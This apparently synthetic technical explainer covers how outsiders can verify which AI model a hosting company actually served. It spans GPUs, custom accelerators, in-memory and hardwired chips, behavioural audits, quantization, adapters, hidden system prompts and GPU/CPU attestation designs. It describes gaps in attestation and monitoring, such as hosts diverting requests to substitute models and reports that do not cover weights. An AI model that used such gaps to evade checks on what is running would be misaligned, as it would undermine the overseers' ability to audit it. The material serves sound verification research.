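# Verifying which AI model ran on GPUs, custom accelerators, in-memory, analog and hardwired chips

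## Kinds of AI chip and what "which model ran" means

Verifying which AI model ran means finding evidence, from outside, that a particular model produced a particular answer. This is needed because few people run large language models themselves. A user sends a question over the internet to a company, which runs a model on its own machines. The company chooses which model file to load, how many bits to use for each number in it, and which chip to run it on, while the user sees only the text that comes back.

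Hosting companies usually run the model they advertise. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 hosted copies of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosting companies. It asked each copy 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", four times each, and compared the answers with profiles of 94 known models. Ninety-two copies answered like the advertised model. One copy advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4 and identified itself as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. Of the other three, one appeared to be the advertised model with its reasoning mode switched off, and two remained unexplained.

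Answers alone give statistical evidence of this sort. Most published methods for getting firmer evidence assume a GPU attached to an ordinary server. How far they apply to other chips depends on how those chips hold a model and on what exactly "ran" means.

### From prompt to answer

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers that training sets for use in it. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes. Quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits, shrinks the file and slightly changes the results.

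Running a trained model is called inference. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the chip multiplies the lists by large tables of weights. This matrix multiplication is nearly all of the work. To do it, the chip multiplies two rows of numbers pair by pair, adds up the products, and repeats this billions of times. Between matrix multiplications, a step called attention updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it.

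Out of the last layer comes one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities. If ℓ(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)/T}}{\sum_u e^{\ell(u)/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens were possible, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of about 73%, and at T = 0.5 about 88%, so a low temperature favours the front-runner. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

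Two identical requests can therefore return different texts even when nothing is wrong. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top score, removes the random draw but not every difference. Parikh cites a measurement in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. The completions differed because the load on a server can change how the chip groups its sums, and therefore how it rounds them.

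### Hashes, signatures and the two parties

In cryptography, the prover is the party that makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Here the prover is usually the hosting company. The verifier may be a customer, an auditor or a government.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or 140 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits itself to one exact file without revealing it, and anyone who later obtains the file can recompute the hash and compare. Changing even the last decimal place of one weight gives a completely different hash, so the comparison shows only whether two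 files are identical, not how similar they are.

A signer creates a digital signature on a message with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the message is true. If the message is "these weights produced that answer", the verifier still has to trust the key holder and what the key holder could observe.

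### Where the weights sit, and whether the bits repeat

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks faster than a general-purpose processor can. Two properties matter most for verification. The first is where the weights are stored while the model runs, because a verifier can easily hash a file as it is loaded into memory, but not weights stored as an electrical property of a circuit. The second is whether the same input always produces the same output bits, because a verifier who repeats a calculation wants to compare the results exactly.

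| Kind of chip | Where the weights sit | Same input, same bits? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Memory beside the processor | Yes, if the software fixes the order of operations |
| TPU, Trainium | Memory beside the processor | Yes, on the same condition |
| Digital processing-in-memory | Memory chips that contain or adjoin small processors | Yes, on the same condition |
| Digital, all weights on the die (NorthPole) | Memory spread among the chip's cores | Yes in principle |
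| Analog in-memory | The memory array itself, as physical quantities | Only approximately |
| Neuromorphic | Beside the artificial neurons, on some chips changing during use | Depends on the design and on whether the chip is learning |
| Fixed architecture, loadable weights (Sohu, as announced) | Memory beside the processor | Yes, on the same condition as a GPU |
| Fixed model | The circuits | Yes, if the design is digital |

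Graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for drawing images and have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. They are von Neumann machines, meaning that their memory is separate from their processor. A GPU has to fetch weights from memory again for each new token, which takes much of the time and energy. It can run practically any model, and it can be set up to produce exactly the same results on every run. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a GPU to score texts one at a time with deterministic software, and repeated runs agree to the last bit. Everyday serving gives up this exact repeatability for speed. Nvidia remained the dominant supplier of accelerators in mid-2026, according to eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments*.

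Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are less general than GPUs. They are built around a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours, which saves trips to memory. The weights still arrive from separate memory, so the von Neumann split remains. Each of these chips can repeat its own results, but a TPU and a GPU with identical weights will generally not match bit for bit, because they add the products in different orders. Both companies rent the chips through their clouds. eWeek describes how large cloud companies and startups more widely are moving towards custom chips to lower the cost of serving models and depend less on one supplier.

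Digital processing-in-memory (PIM) reduces the fetching of weights by putting small processors inside or beside the memory chips, where each processor works on the weights stored next to it. The French company UPMEM has sold memory modules of this kind, and Samsung and SK hynix have made memory chips with built-in arithmetic units. PIM is still little used for serving large language models.

IBM's NorthPole goes further and uses no outside memory during inference. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with a 16-by-16 grid of cores, each with its own memory, and 192 megabytes across the grid for weights and intermediate values. During inference, only inputs and outputs enter or leave the chip. That is little memory for a language model, so the engineers split one across many chips. IBM's Granite 3.3 model,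 with 8 billion weights in 40 layers, takes up 84 cards, with two for each layer and four for the output. At start-up, software loads each card with its share of the model. After that, the cards pass small lists of numbers to one another, and the weights stay where they are. Ordinary processors in the host server still split the prompt into tokens and manage the growing text, so evidence about the NorthPole cards alone would not cover the whole path from question to answer.

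DeBole and colleagues at IBM call the system a research prototype, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *NorthPole AI Processor Flight Testing* calls the same processor commercial. IBM's description is the safer one to rely on. Modha (2026), the chip's lead designer, announced in August on the blog that carries *False Positives and False Negatives* that he had become founder and chief executive of a startup, which has not said what it makes.

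Non-von Neumann chips are not necessarily noisy or impossible to check exactly, although people sometimes assume they are because they think of them as loosely brain-like. NorthPole is the best counterexample. It is fully digital, and its language models run mostly on small integers, which add up to the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space set aside for it. Floating-point numbers, the usual choice on GPUs, can give different totals in different orders because each addition is rounded. Exact repetition may therefore be easier on a non-von Neumann chip than on a GPU. The table includes the qualification "in principle" because NorthPole also supports 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, and because a served model depends on the host's software as well.

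Noise proper enters with analog in-memory computing. Such a chip stores each weight as a physical quantity, often the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how readily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of an array. The current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents in a column add up on their shared wire:

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

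Here G is the conductance at row i and column j, V is the input voltage, and I is the current that leaves the column. The array performs a matrix multiplication in one step, without moving the weights. But conductances differ from their targets, drift over time and change with temperature, so the result is close to the intended one and varies from run to run. The array stores the weights as conductances, which can be measured with some error, rather than as a file that can be hashed. Analog chips exist mainly as research devices and as products for small, low-power uses.

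Neuromorphic chips borrow more from the brain. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) describe processors that keep memory and computation in one place and compute only when an event arrives as a short pulse, called a spike. On some of them, local learning rules change the weights during use. Kashif and colleagues argue that this undermines audits which depend on freezing, copying or inspecting a model. The argument is strong for a chip that learns as it runs, because the weights that produced an answer may no longer exist a few hours later. It does not apply to every chip called neuromorphic. The paper includes NorthPole as an example, but IBM trains NorthPole's models offline and loads them as fixed numbers. Some neuromorphic chips are digital and others mix digital and analog parts, so a verifier cannot tell from the label alone whether repeated runs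 will give identical bits. The field is commercially young, and the paper describes the move from laboratory prototypes to real-world systems as still to come.

The last two kinds of chip give up flexibility for speed. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, built into its circuits. Etched counted 528 units for matrix arithmetic in Nvidia's H100 GPU, each with 512 multiply-add circuits of roughly 10,000 transistors. That makes 2.7 billion transistors, or 3.3% of the chip's 80 billion. It reasoned that much of the rest makes the GPU programmable, and that a chip that runs only transformers could use that space for arithmetic. Sohu would still load its weights from memory, so a verifier who knew that an answer came from such a chip would know only that some transformer produced it, which could be Llama,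 a retrained Llama or a rival's model.

Etched has since changed course. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company turned to chips that support a variety of architectures. Converge Digest still classifies the product as transformer-specific, but its own list of models running on the racks includes Mamba, which is not a transformer. The 2024 announcement had said the chip would be useless if architectures like Mamba took over, so Deutscher's account fits the evidence better. *Frontier Inference Clusters* (Etched, 2026) claims more than $1 billion in customer contracts. *From Zero to One* (Etched, 2026) announced in August that the company had shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street, which had installed it in July, according to Deutscher. Sohu as first described is best treated as an example of a design, since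 a verifier is unlikely to find it in a data centre.

A chip can also have one model's weights built into its circuits during manufacture. The startup Taalas has put a first product of this kind, a hardwired Llama 3.1 8B, online as a test service.

### Three claims inside "model M ran"

Saying that model M produced an answer can mean that the machine had M's weights loaded, that it computed the same function as M, or that it behaved like M. People confuse these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

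The claim about weights concerns a specific file. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which measured hosted open models across many providers, distinguishes the exact released weights from a named variant (such as a dated release or an instruction-tuned version) and from the whole family. Of these three, only the exact weights have a hash. A hosting company that advertises "DeepSeek" has promised only some model from that family.

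Two models compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) formally defines two encoders (the parts of a model that turn text into internal numbers) as equivalent when they compute the same numbers for all input strings. Models with different weights can compute the same function. For example, shuffling the internal units of a layer and moving their connections along with them changes the file's hash but not the function, apart from rounding. The same file can also yield slightly different numbers on two kinds of chip, so identical weights don't guarantee identical outputs. Nobody can try all inputs, so in practice people who check a function test a sample and allow a tolerance.

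A model's behaviour is the pattern of its answers over many prompts. It depends on settings outside the model. Raising the temperature, for example, changes the mix of answers but not the scores underneath. How similar two models appear also depends on how closely they are compared. In Parikh's audit, a fine-grained comparison marked 22 of the 96 hosted copies as different from other hosts' copies of the same model, but 18 of those 22 were still closer to the claimed model than to any of the 93 others. Similar behaviour does not establish a shared origin either. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but among the 94 profiles, Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B are each other's nearest neighbours. Parikh concludes that the two answer alike, but does not claim that one is a copy of the other.

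**A quantized copy.** Suppose a host rounds M's weights from 16 bits to 4. The new file has a different hash, and the function it computes changes slightly for every input. Whether the model's behaviour has changed is contested. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares five models at several precisions on standard tests and finds no loss of accuracy greater than 3.1 percentage points, although the kinds of mistake shifted. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that a model and its quantized copy may both score 75% but get different questions right.

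Safety behaviour is even less predictable. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that on one test of refusal, a 4-bit copy of the small model Qwen2.5-3B failed to refuse more often than the original. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the particular pattern of rounding mattered. A second rounding method reproduced the change in Qwen but not in a small Llama model. A third had no effect on either model, but a fourth, with as many bits per weight as the third, changed Qwen's behaviour again. A "4-bit" label therefore doesn't show whether a copy's safety behaviour has changed, and each copy needs to be compared with the original.

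Auditors disagree on whether such a copy counts as M. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats a quantized version as a substitute that an audit should catch. *API-TAIL* counts some changes of precision as honest serving, but keeps hosts with 4-bit floating-point weights in a separate group. Outsiders can sometimes detect the difference. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a classifier using eight short answers scored a perfect 1.00 at distinguishing a 16-bit host of Qwen3 235B from an 8-bit host, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.67 on two hosts of DeepSeek V3.2, at 4 and 8 bits. The hosts were different companies, though, so the classifier may have detected differences other than precision.

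On some chips, a verifier has to decide what "which model ran" means. NorthPole's memory favours low-precision numbers, and the 8-billion-weight Granite model runs there with 4-bit weights. DeBole and colleagues rounded the weights, then trained the 4-bit model further until it was about as accurate as the original. Its weights are not the published ones, so the claim that "Granite 3.3" ran on that rack is true if it refers to the model's accuracy and false if it refers to the exact weights.

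**A small adapter on unchanged weights.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. In the usual form, known as LoRA, a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx, where W is the original table of weights, x is the input, and B and A are two thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, adds about 131,000, less than 1%. A hash of the original file still matches, so a report that M's weights were loaded would be true. But the model now computes a different function, and the adapter's maker can change its behaviour greatly. This can happen even on a chip whose weights are fixed at manufacture, since Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* says that Taalas's chip accepts adapters. A claim about weights can therefore establish which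 model ran only if it covers everything that was loaded.

**A changed system prompt.** A system prompt is text that the host places before the user's message, often without showing it. The weights are still M's, and the model still computes the same function of its complete input. But the user supplies only part of that input, so to them the service behaves differently. Such additions are common. When Parikh asked models for the date, the question came to 12 input tokens on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Most of the 1,247 came from a cache of previously processed text, so the same long prefix evidently goes in front of every message. One host of the model Kimi K2.5 charged for 19 more tokens than its peers did, but only one more when Parikh sent a system prompt, which suggests that Parikh's prompt replaced a default one.

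Tests that read only a model's output become less reliable when the host adds instructions to the prompt. In Parikh's trials, a bland one-line prompt lowered the rate of correct identification by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that such tests can wrongly indicate that an honest host has swapped the model when it has only added instructions. By Parikh's account of that work, two of these tests wrongly rejected honest models 67% and 53% of the time. Li and colleagues define a hosted service by its provider, interface, context limits, price, speed, reliability and date as well as its model, so they would say that the added instructions change the service but not the model. A regulator concerned about harmful answers may well care more about the service.

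**The right model is loaded, but another one answers.** A host can keep M in memory, with weights that match every hash, and send some requests to a cheaper model. The claim about weights is then true, but the claims about function and behaviour are false for the diverted requests. Each answer may look normal on its own. *API-TAIL* scores each returned text by how surprising it would be if M had written it. It first adjusts for an unknown temperature across the whole batch, so that an honest host is not penalised for its temperature setting, and then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, a tenth of which went to a substitute, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged none of 26 honest hosts more than 7% of the time. In one of the remaining settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, from the developer's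 own platform, and the audit caught nothing, even with 400 requests. Inspecting that machine's memory would also have missed the swap, because the right weights were there, unless something tied those weights to the answer the user received.

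## What attestation on GPUs proves about a model

Attestation is a signed report in which a piece of hardware identifies itself and lists the software it has started. Companies use it mainly to assure customers that a rented machine keeps their data private. The standard report from a GPU contains nothing about a model's weights, so identifying which model produced an answer requires further evidence.

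### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation begins with a root of trust, a component that holds a secret key and on which all later checks depend. Nvidia has published only overviews of how this works on its H100 GPU, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the details from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. Nvidia burns a different secret key into each chip during manufacture, and only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also certifies that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

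When the GPU starts, each stage checks the signature on the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) before running it. The chip also hashes the firmware. Engineers call these hashes measurements, and the whole process measured boot. The H100 combines its built-in secret with some of the measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.

A verifier requests a report by sending a nonce, a random number used only once. The reply must include the nonce, so nobody can pass off an earlier report as a new one. An H100 report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration, and the chip signs the whole report.

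The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of approved hashes for that version of the software and compares them with the report, and verification fails if any hash doesn't match.

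Passing attestation shows, in Nvidia's words, that the GPU is genuine and "running authentic NVIDIA firmware". It can't show which model is loaded, because Nvidia publishes the same approved values for every customer, whatever models they run. The attestation report also doesn't cover the driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. Evidence about the driver has to come from the server's main processor.

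### Joining the processor and the GPU

The serving software runs on the main processor, and the weights usually pass through it on their way to the GPU. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect both there by creating a confidential virtual machine. This is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, and the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the machine's operator never receives.

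The processor has its own root of trust and its own measured boot. It keeps a running record of what the virtual machine loads in special registers, which software can add to but not overwrite:

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here r is the register's value, m is the measurement of the next component, ‖ joins them end to end, and H is a hash function. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. *Verifying Your Deployment*, from the AI company Cohere, lists four such registers on Intel's version, covering the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel and operating system, and the serving software with its configuration. A fifth value records the virtual machine's state at launch.

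The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Data passes between the processor and the GPU through memory that the operator can see, so the sender encrypts or signs it first. The GPU also blocks the operator from most of its controls. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control area from outside, and in confidential mode 99.78% returned zero. About a thousand still returned other values, and Nvidia has not documented what they are for.

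A verifier can get the evidence about the processor and the GPU in one package. Intel's attestation service checks the processor's report itself, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's service, and includes Nvidia's signed result in its own. Alternatively, measured software inside the virtual machine can check the GPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a research design for a hosted model in which the serving program starts only after this check succeeds. A user who trusts the measured software doesn't have to examine the GPU's report separately.

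*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with confidential mode on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode lowered throughput by about 1–3% with well-configured software. Standard serving software lost 30–40% in some setups, which Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, attribute to avoidable settings. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds.

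### From a valid report to "model M produced this answer"

Suppose the reports from both chips pass every check. Five premises are needed to get from there to the conclusion that model M produced a particular answer:

1. The hardware is genuine.
2. Its signing key is secret, so nobody else can produce such a report.
3. The verifier knows what the measured software does.
4. That software loads M's weights, and nothing else that would change the answer.
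5. This answer came from that machine.

The certificates support the claim that the hardware is genuine, as long as the manufacturer issues them only for real chips. No report can show that the key is secret. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or someone has extracted it. The verifier has to rely on the chip's design to keep the key secret.

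The attestation report identifies the measured software by its hash, but a hash doesn't show what a program does. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. A trusted firm can audit the software, or the software can be published for anyone to inspect. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, anyone can compile it and see whether the hash matches. Without such a check, a pass may mean only that the host is running software the host itself approved.

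The standard report does not establish what the software loads. Serving software is often a general-purpose program that loads whatever model file it is given, and the file may arrive after the program has started. If the program accepts any file, the report is the same for every model. The fourth premise also has to rule out adapters and second models, which a hash of M's file would not cover.

A nonce shows that the machine replied recently, but it doesn't connect the machine to a particular piece of text. To do that, software inside the TEE can generate a fresh key pair and put the public key in the signed report. A customer who encrypts a question with that key knows that only the attested environment can read it. This may be enough for the customer, but a regulator checking later would have to trust the customer's account of the answer. If the TEE also signed each answer, the regulator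 could check the signature. Either way, the verifier still needs to know what software the TEE is running, because a program could receive the question and then forward it to another model.

### Putting the weights into the evidence

The simplest published remedy is to put the hash of the weights into software that the processor already measures. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does this for the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the configuration. A loader compares the downloaded files with the expected hashes and lets the model start only if they match. Running a different model therefore requires different software, which changes the attestation report.

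*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an alternative for companies that keep their weights secret. An open-source server hashes whatever weights it loads and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. The verifier can trust this hash because the server's code is public and measured. Separately, an auditing program in its own TEE tests the weights and certifies the results, such as how well the model resists malicious prompts, together with a hash of the weights. If the two hashes match, a customer knows that the running model is the one that was audited, without seeing the weights.

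Both methods require hashing a very large file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes doing this on the GPU. The framework, from Intel Labs, splits the model into chunks, hashes many of them in parallel, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, changing one of 128 chunks means recomputing its hash and the seven above it instead of hashing the whole file again. The design is also meant to prevent the weights from changing between the check and the copy to the GPU, which is possible in current practice because the CPU checks them first and copies them afterward.

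Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100 GB model can take several minutes on the main processor and that a GPU cuts this to seconds. Their discussion gives no measured time for a model of that size, and no figure for how much repeated checking would slow down a model in use. The saving may be smaller than this suggests, because they also estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. A host that hashes the weights once at start-up could tolerate either estimate.

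Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification only as future features, which depend on an Intel technology for extending the processor's TEE to attached accelerators. Their sample code also hashes the model file and then reads it from disk a second time to load it, so the file could change between the check and the load.

**Weight Custody Manifest.** A model's weights can also stay unreadable to a host until its machine passes attestation. The company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest names the weights and lists the serving software that may use them, and both the model's builder and the custodian of the key sign it. The weights travel encrypted. When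 a machine requests the decryption key, a key server sends it a single-use random number. The machine returns a report that includes this number and a temporary public key. If the report matches the manifest, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can open it. The machine must renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

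OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence. According to Pogorelec, it runs in a single ordinary Python program, with synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder for the key. When Siddique ran it, the program released the placeholder for an approved software measurement and withheld it for a changed one, but it loaded no weights and used no secure hardware. The standard's 91 public tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic and skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

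Even on real hardware, the manifest would address the model owner's concern rather than the customer's. Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer", meaning that it stops whoever runs the machine from copying or misusing the weights. Releasing the key shows that approved software was able to decrypt M, but not that M produced a given answer, unless that software can run nothing else. Nvidia has published a similar reference design. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner sets the conditions for releasing the key, and the customer controls the data that goes in and out.

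**A certificate for each answer.** Two research designs from autumn 2026 come closer to the full claim. *KNOX* (2026), a proposed test environment for regulators, has the TEE produce a signature for every call to a model:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(w, x, y),\ \text{GPU report}\big)$$

Here w is the weights, x is the complete input (including any context added to the prompt), and y is the output. The software hashes the weights once per run and each input and output as it occurs, so the extra work per answer is small. Someone who later has w's hash, x and y can check that they belong together. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs the model and each input separately, then signs the answer together with those signatures and the system prompt. If the host secretly changed the system prompt, the certificate would no longer match the agreed one. In both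 designs, the verifier must still know that the measured software hashes everything that affects the answer, including adapters.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is in use, found in September that no vendor offered a certificate binding an answer to its input and the model's weights. The closest it found were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning, which cover only part of the process. Sharif's 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would have developers sign their weights and hosts sign each answer. It is an individual's draft and not yet a standard.

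### What outsiders can check at Cohere and Apple

Cohere offers attestation to paying customers through Model Vault Encrypted, a beta service that runs models on Nvidia GPUs inside confidential virtual machines. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the checks. The customer runs a small program, the proxy, on its own computer. On AMD servers, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, checks the processor's part against AMD's certificates and sends the GPU's part to Nvidia's service. On Intel servers, Intel checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. If any step fails, the proxy does not send the customer's data.

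The proxy compares the measurements with a published policy, which lists approved values. Each release of the policy is signed and recorded in a public log, so Cohere can't secretly change the list. Cohere says that the software is open source and reproducible, which would let a customer rebuild it and compare the hashes. The customer can also confirm that the encryption key belongs to an attested environment. Environments that pass the same checks may share keys, so the customer learns that an approved machine handled the request, but not necessarily which one. Cohere describes the green shield in its app as informational, because nothing connects it to a particular request, so it can't replace the proxy's checks.

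It is less clear whether any of this identifies the model. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the model changes the measurements. But *Remote Attestation* lists the measured items as firmware, kernel, serving software, container policy and the GPU's firmware and driver, with no mention of weights. Both could be true if the measured software contains a hash of the weights, as in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, but Cohere's documentation doesn't explain how changing the model would change the measurements. A customer would have to look for the answer in the published code. Every response comes with a certificate that the customer can keep. It covers the policy, the processor, the GPU and the software, but Cohere doesn't describe it as covering the question, the answer or the weights, so it falls short of the certificate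 that *Beyond Training* looked for.

Apple's case is larger and, so far, harder for an outsider to check. Private Cloud Compute handles Apple users' AI requests when a phone or laptop can't. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple promised to publish all the programs for inspection, provide research tools, and give security researchers access to live machines through its bug bounty programme. It said the protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview and the detailed security guide would follow later in the year.

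Apple's system goes further than Cohere's service in two ways. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it can add entries but not change old ones. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor could not fake it alone. But Apple designed these features to protect privacy, and it doesn't say in its announcement whether the measurements include the model's weights. A researcher could therefore establish what software handles a request without learning which model answered it.

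### Physical access and trust in the manufacturer

Confidential computing was designed to protect a customer from the cloud company or a dishonest employee there. A regulator checking an AI company has a harder problem, because the company may own the chips and can keep them in a locked building for years. Nvidia's protections are meant to stop an operator who controls the server's software, watches the traffic between the chips or removes the GPU, but they exclude sophisticated physical attacks on the chip itself. Gu and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult and likely to destroy the GPU, but that risk deters an operator with thousands of GPUs much less than someone with only one. Attestation also identifies a chip without showing where it is, so a regulator needs separate checks to establish its location.

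Researchers have published attacks that undermine some of these guarantees. One, reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), affects whether a customer is really connected to the machine it verified. The report includes no reply from the chipmakers. Vendors issue firmware updates for known processor flaws, and an attestation report shows the installed security version, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack the updates. Updates don't help with the physical attacks that the vendors exclude. Cohere's *Security Model* lists deep physical access and leaks through signals such as timing as remaining risks.

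The manufacturer is the hardest party for a verifier to avoid trusting. Nvidia puts the secret into the GPU, issues its certificate, writes the closed firmware, publishes the approved hashes and runs the service that compares them. A verifier can compare the hashes itself, but it can't inspect most of the rest. When Nvidia GPUs are in another company's data centre, the manufacturer and the operator are at least separate, and both would have to cooperate to deceive a verifier with false certificates. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, in which case the company that vouches for the hardware may be the one the verifier is trying to check.

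## Attestation on TPUs, Trainium, IPUs and processing-in-memory

Google and Amazon both run AI chips of their own design in their data centres. The component that signs the attestation report determines what a verifier can learn about such a chip. A chip with its own root of trust, such as Nvidia's H100, can attest itself by signing a report about its own firmware and settings. If the chip signs nothing, another component in the host, such as the server's processor or a security chip on the circuit board, can report on the software that controls it. A valid signature from the host shows that approved software controlled the machine, but the verifier has to trust that software to have confirmed that the accelerator was genuine and used it as claimed.

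### What 51 published designs leave out

In *SoK*, a survey presented in February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 51 designs that extend a TEE to an accelerator and sorted them by where their controlling parts are located.

- **Host designs (16).** Privileged software on the processor decides who can reach the accelerator, which often needs no changes.
- **Accelerator designs (31).** The accelerator itself, or security hardware added beside it, takes over this control. The H100 belongs here.
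- **Mixed designs (4).** Software on the processor protects a task on its way in and out, and hardware on the accelerator protects it during the calculation. Three of the four follow an industry standard called TDISP. It lets a processor's TEE establish trust in a device connected over PCIe, the usual link between a processor and its add-in cards, and encrypt the traffic between them.

These labels don't show whether a chip can attest itself. Twelve of the 31 accelerator designs have no attestation module and only encrypt data or control access to it. Three others put the root of trust in separate hardware on the link between the processor and the accelerator. This hardware can attest an ordinary accelerator but is not part of the accelerator.

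Of the 51 designs, 42 rely on a processor's TEE, so evidence about the accelerator is usually no more trustworthy than the evidence about the processor. Forty-three support a single type of accelerator, and adapting one to another type takes substantial work because drivers, memory management and commands differ. Only 12 have published source code.

Attestation is one of the weakest parts of the designs. They used 44 different accelerators, 34 of which had no attestation. Wang and colleagues found complete attestation only on particular chips from Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia. The figure of 34 probably overstates the gap in today's data centres, since 18 of those devices are Nvidia products and several are old gaming cards. But the gap is real for other chips. Five of the designs used simulated Google TPUs and none ran on a real one, and the list of accelerators includes no Amazon chip or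 processing-in-memory device.

Even where attestation exists, it may not cover a whole model. Wang and colleagues point out that current designs mainly protect individual commands, such as one copy from memory. A model runs as a long series of commands, each using earlier results, so checking them one by one doesn't show that the whole series was the right one. They recommend following a Huawei design that protects the order of the commands as well as the commands themselves.

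Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) divides the options differently, into native support and bridging. With native support, the accelerator decrypts its own inputs, keeps them in private memory, switches off debugging tools and signs its own attestation. In one version, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, so the processor passes along data it can't read and needs no TEE. In the other, the processor and accelerator each have a TEE and share an encrypted channel.

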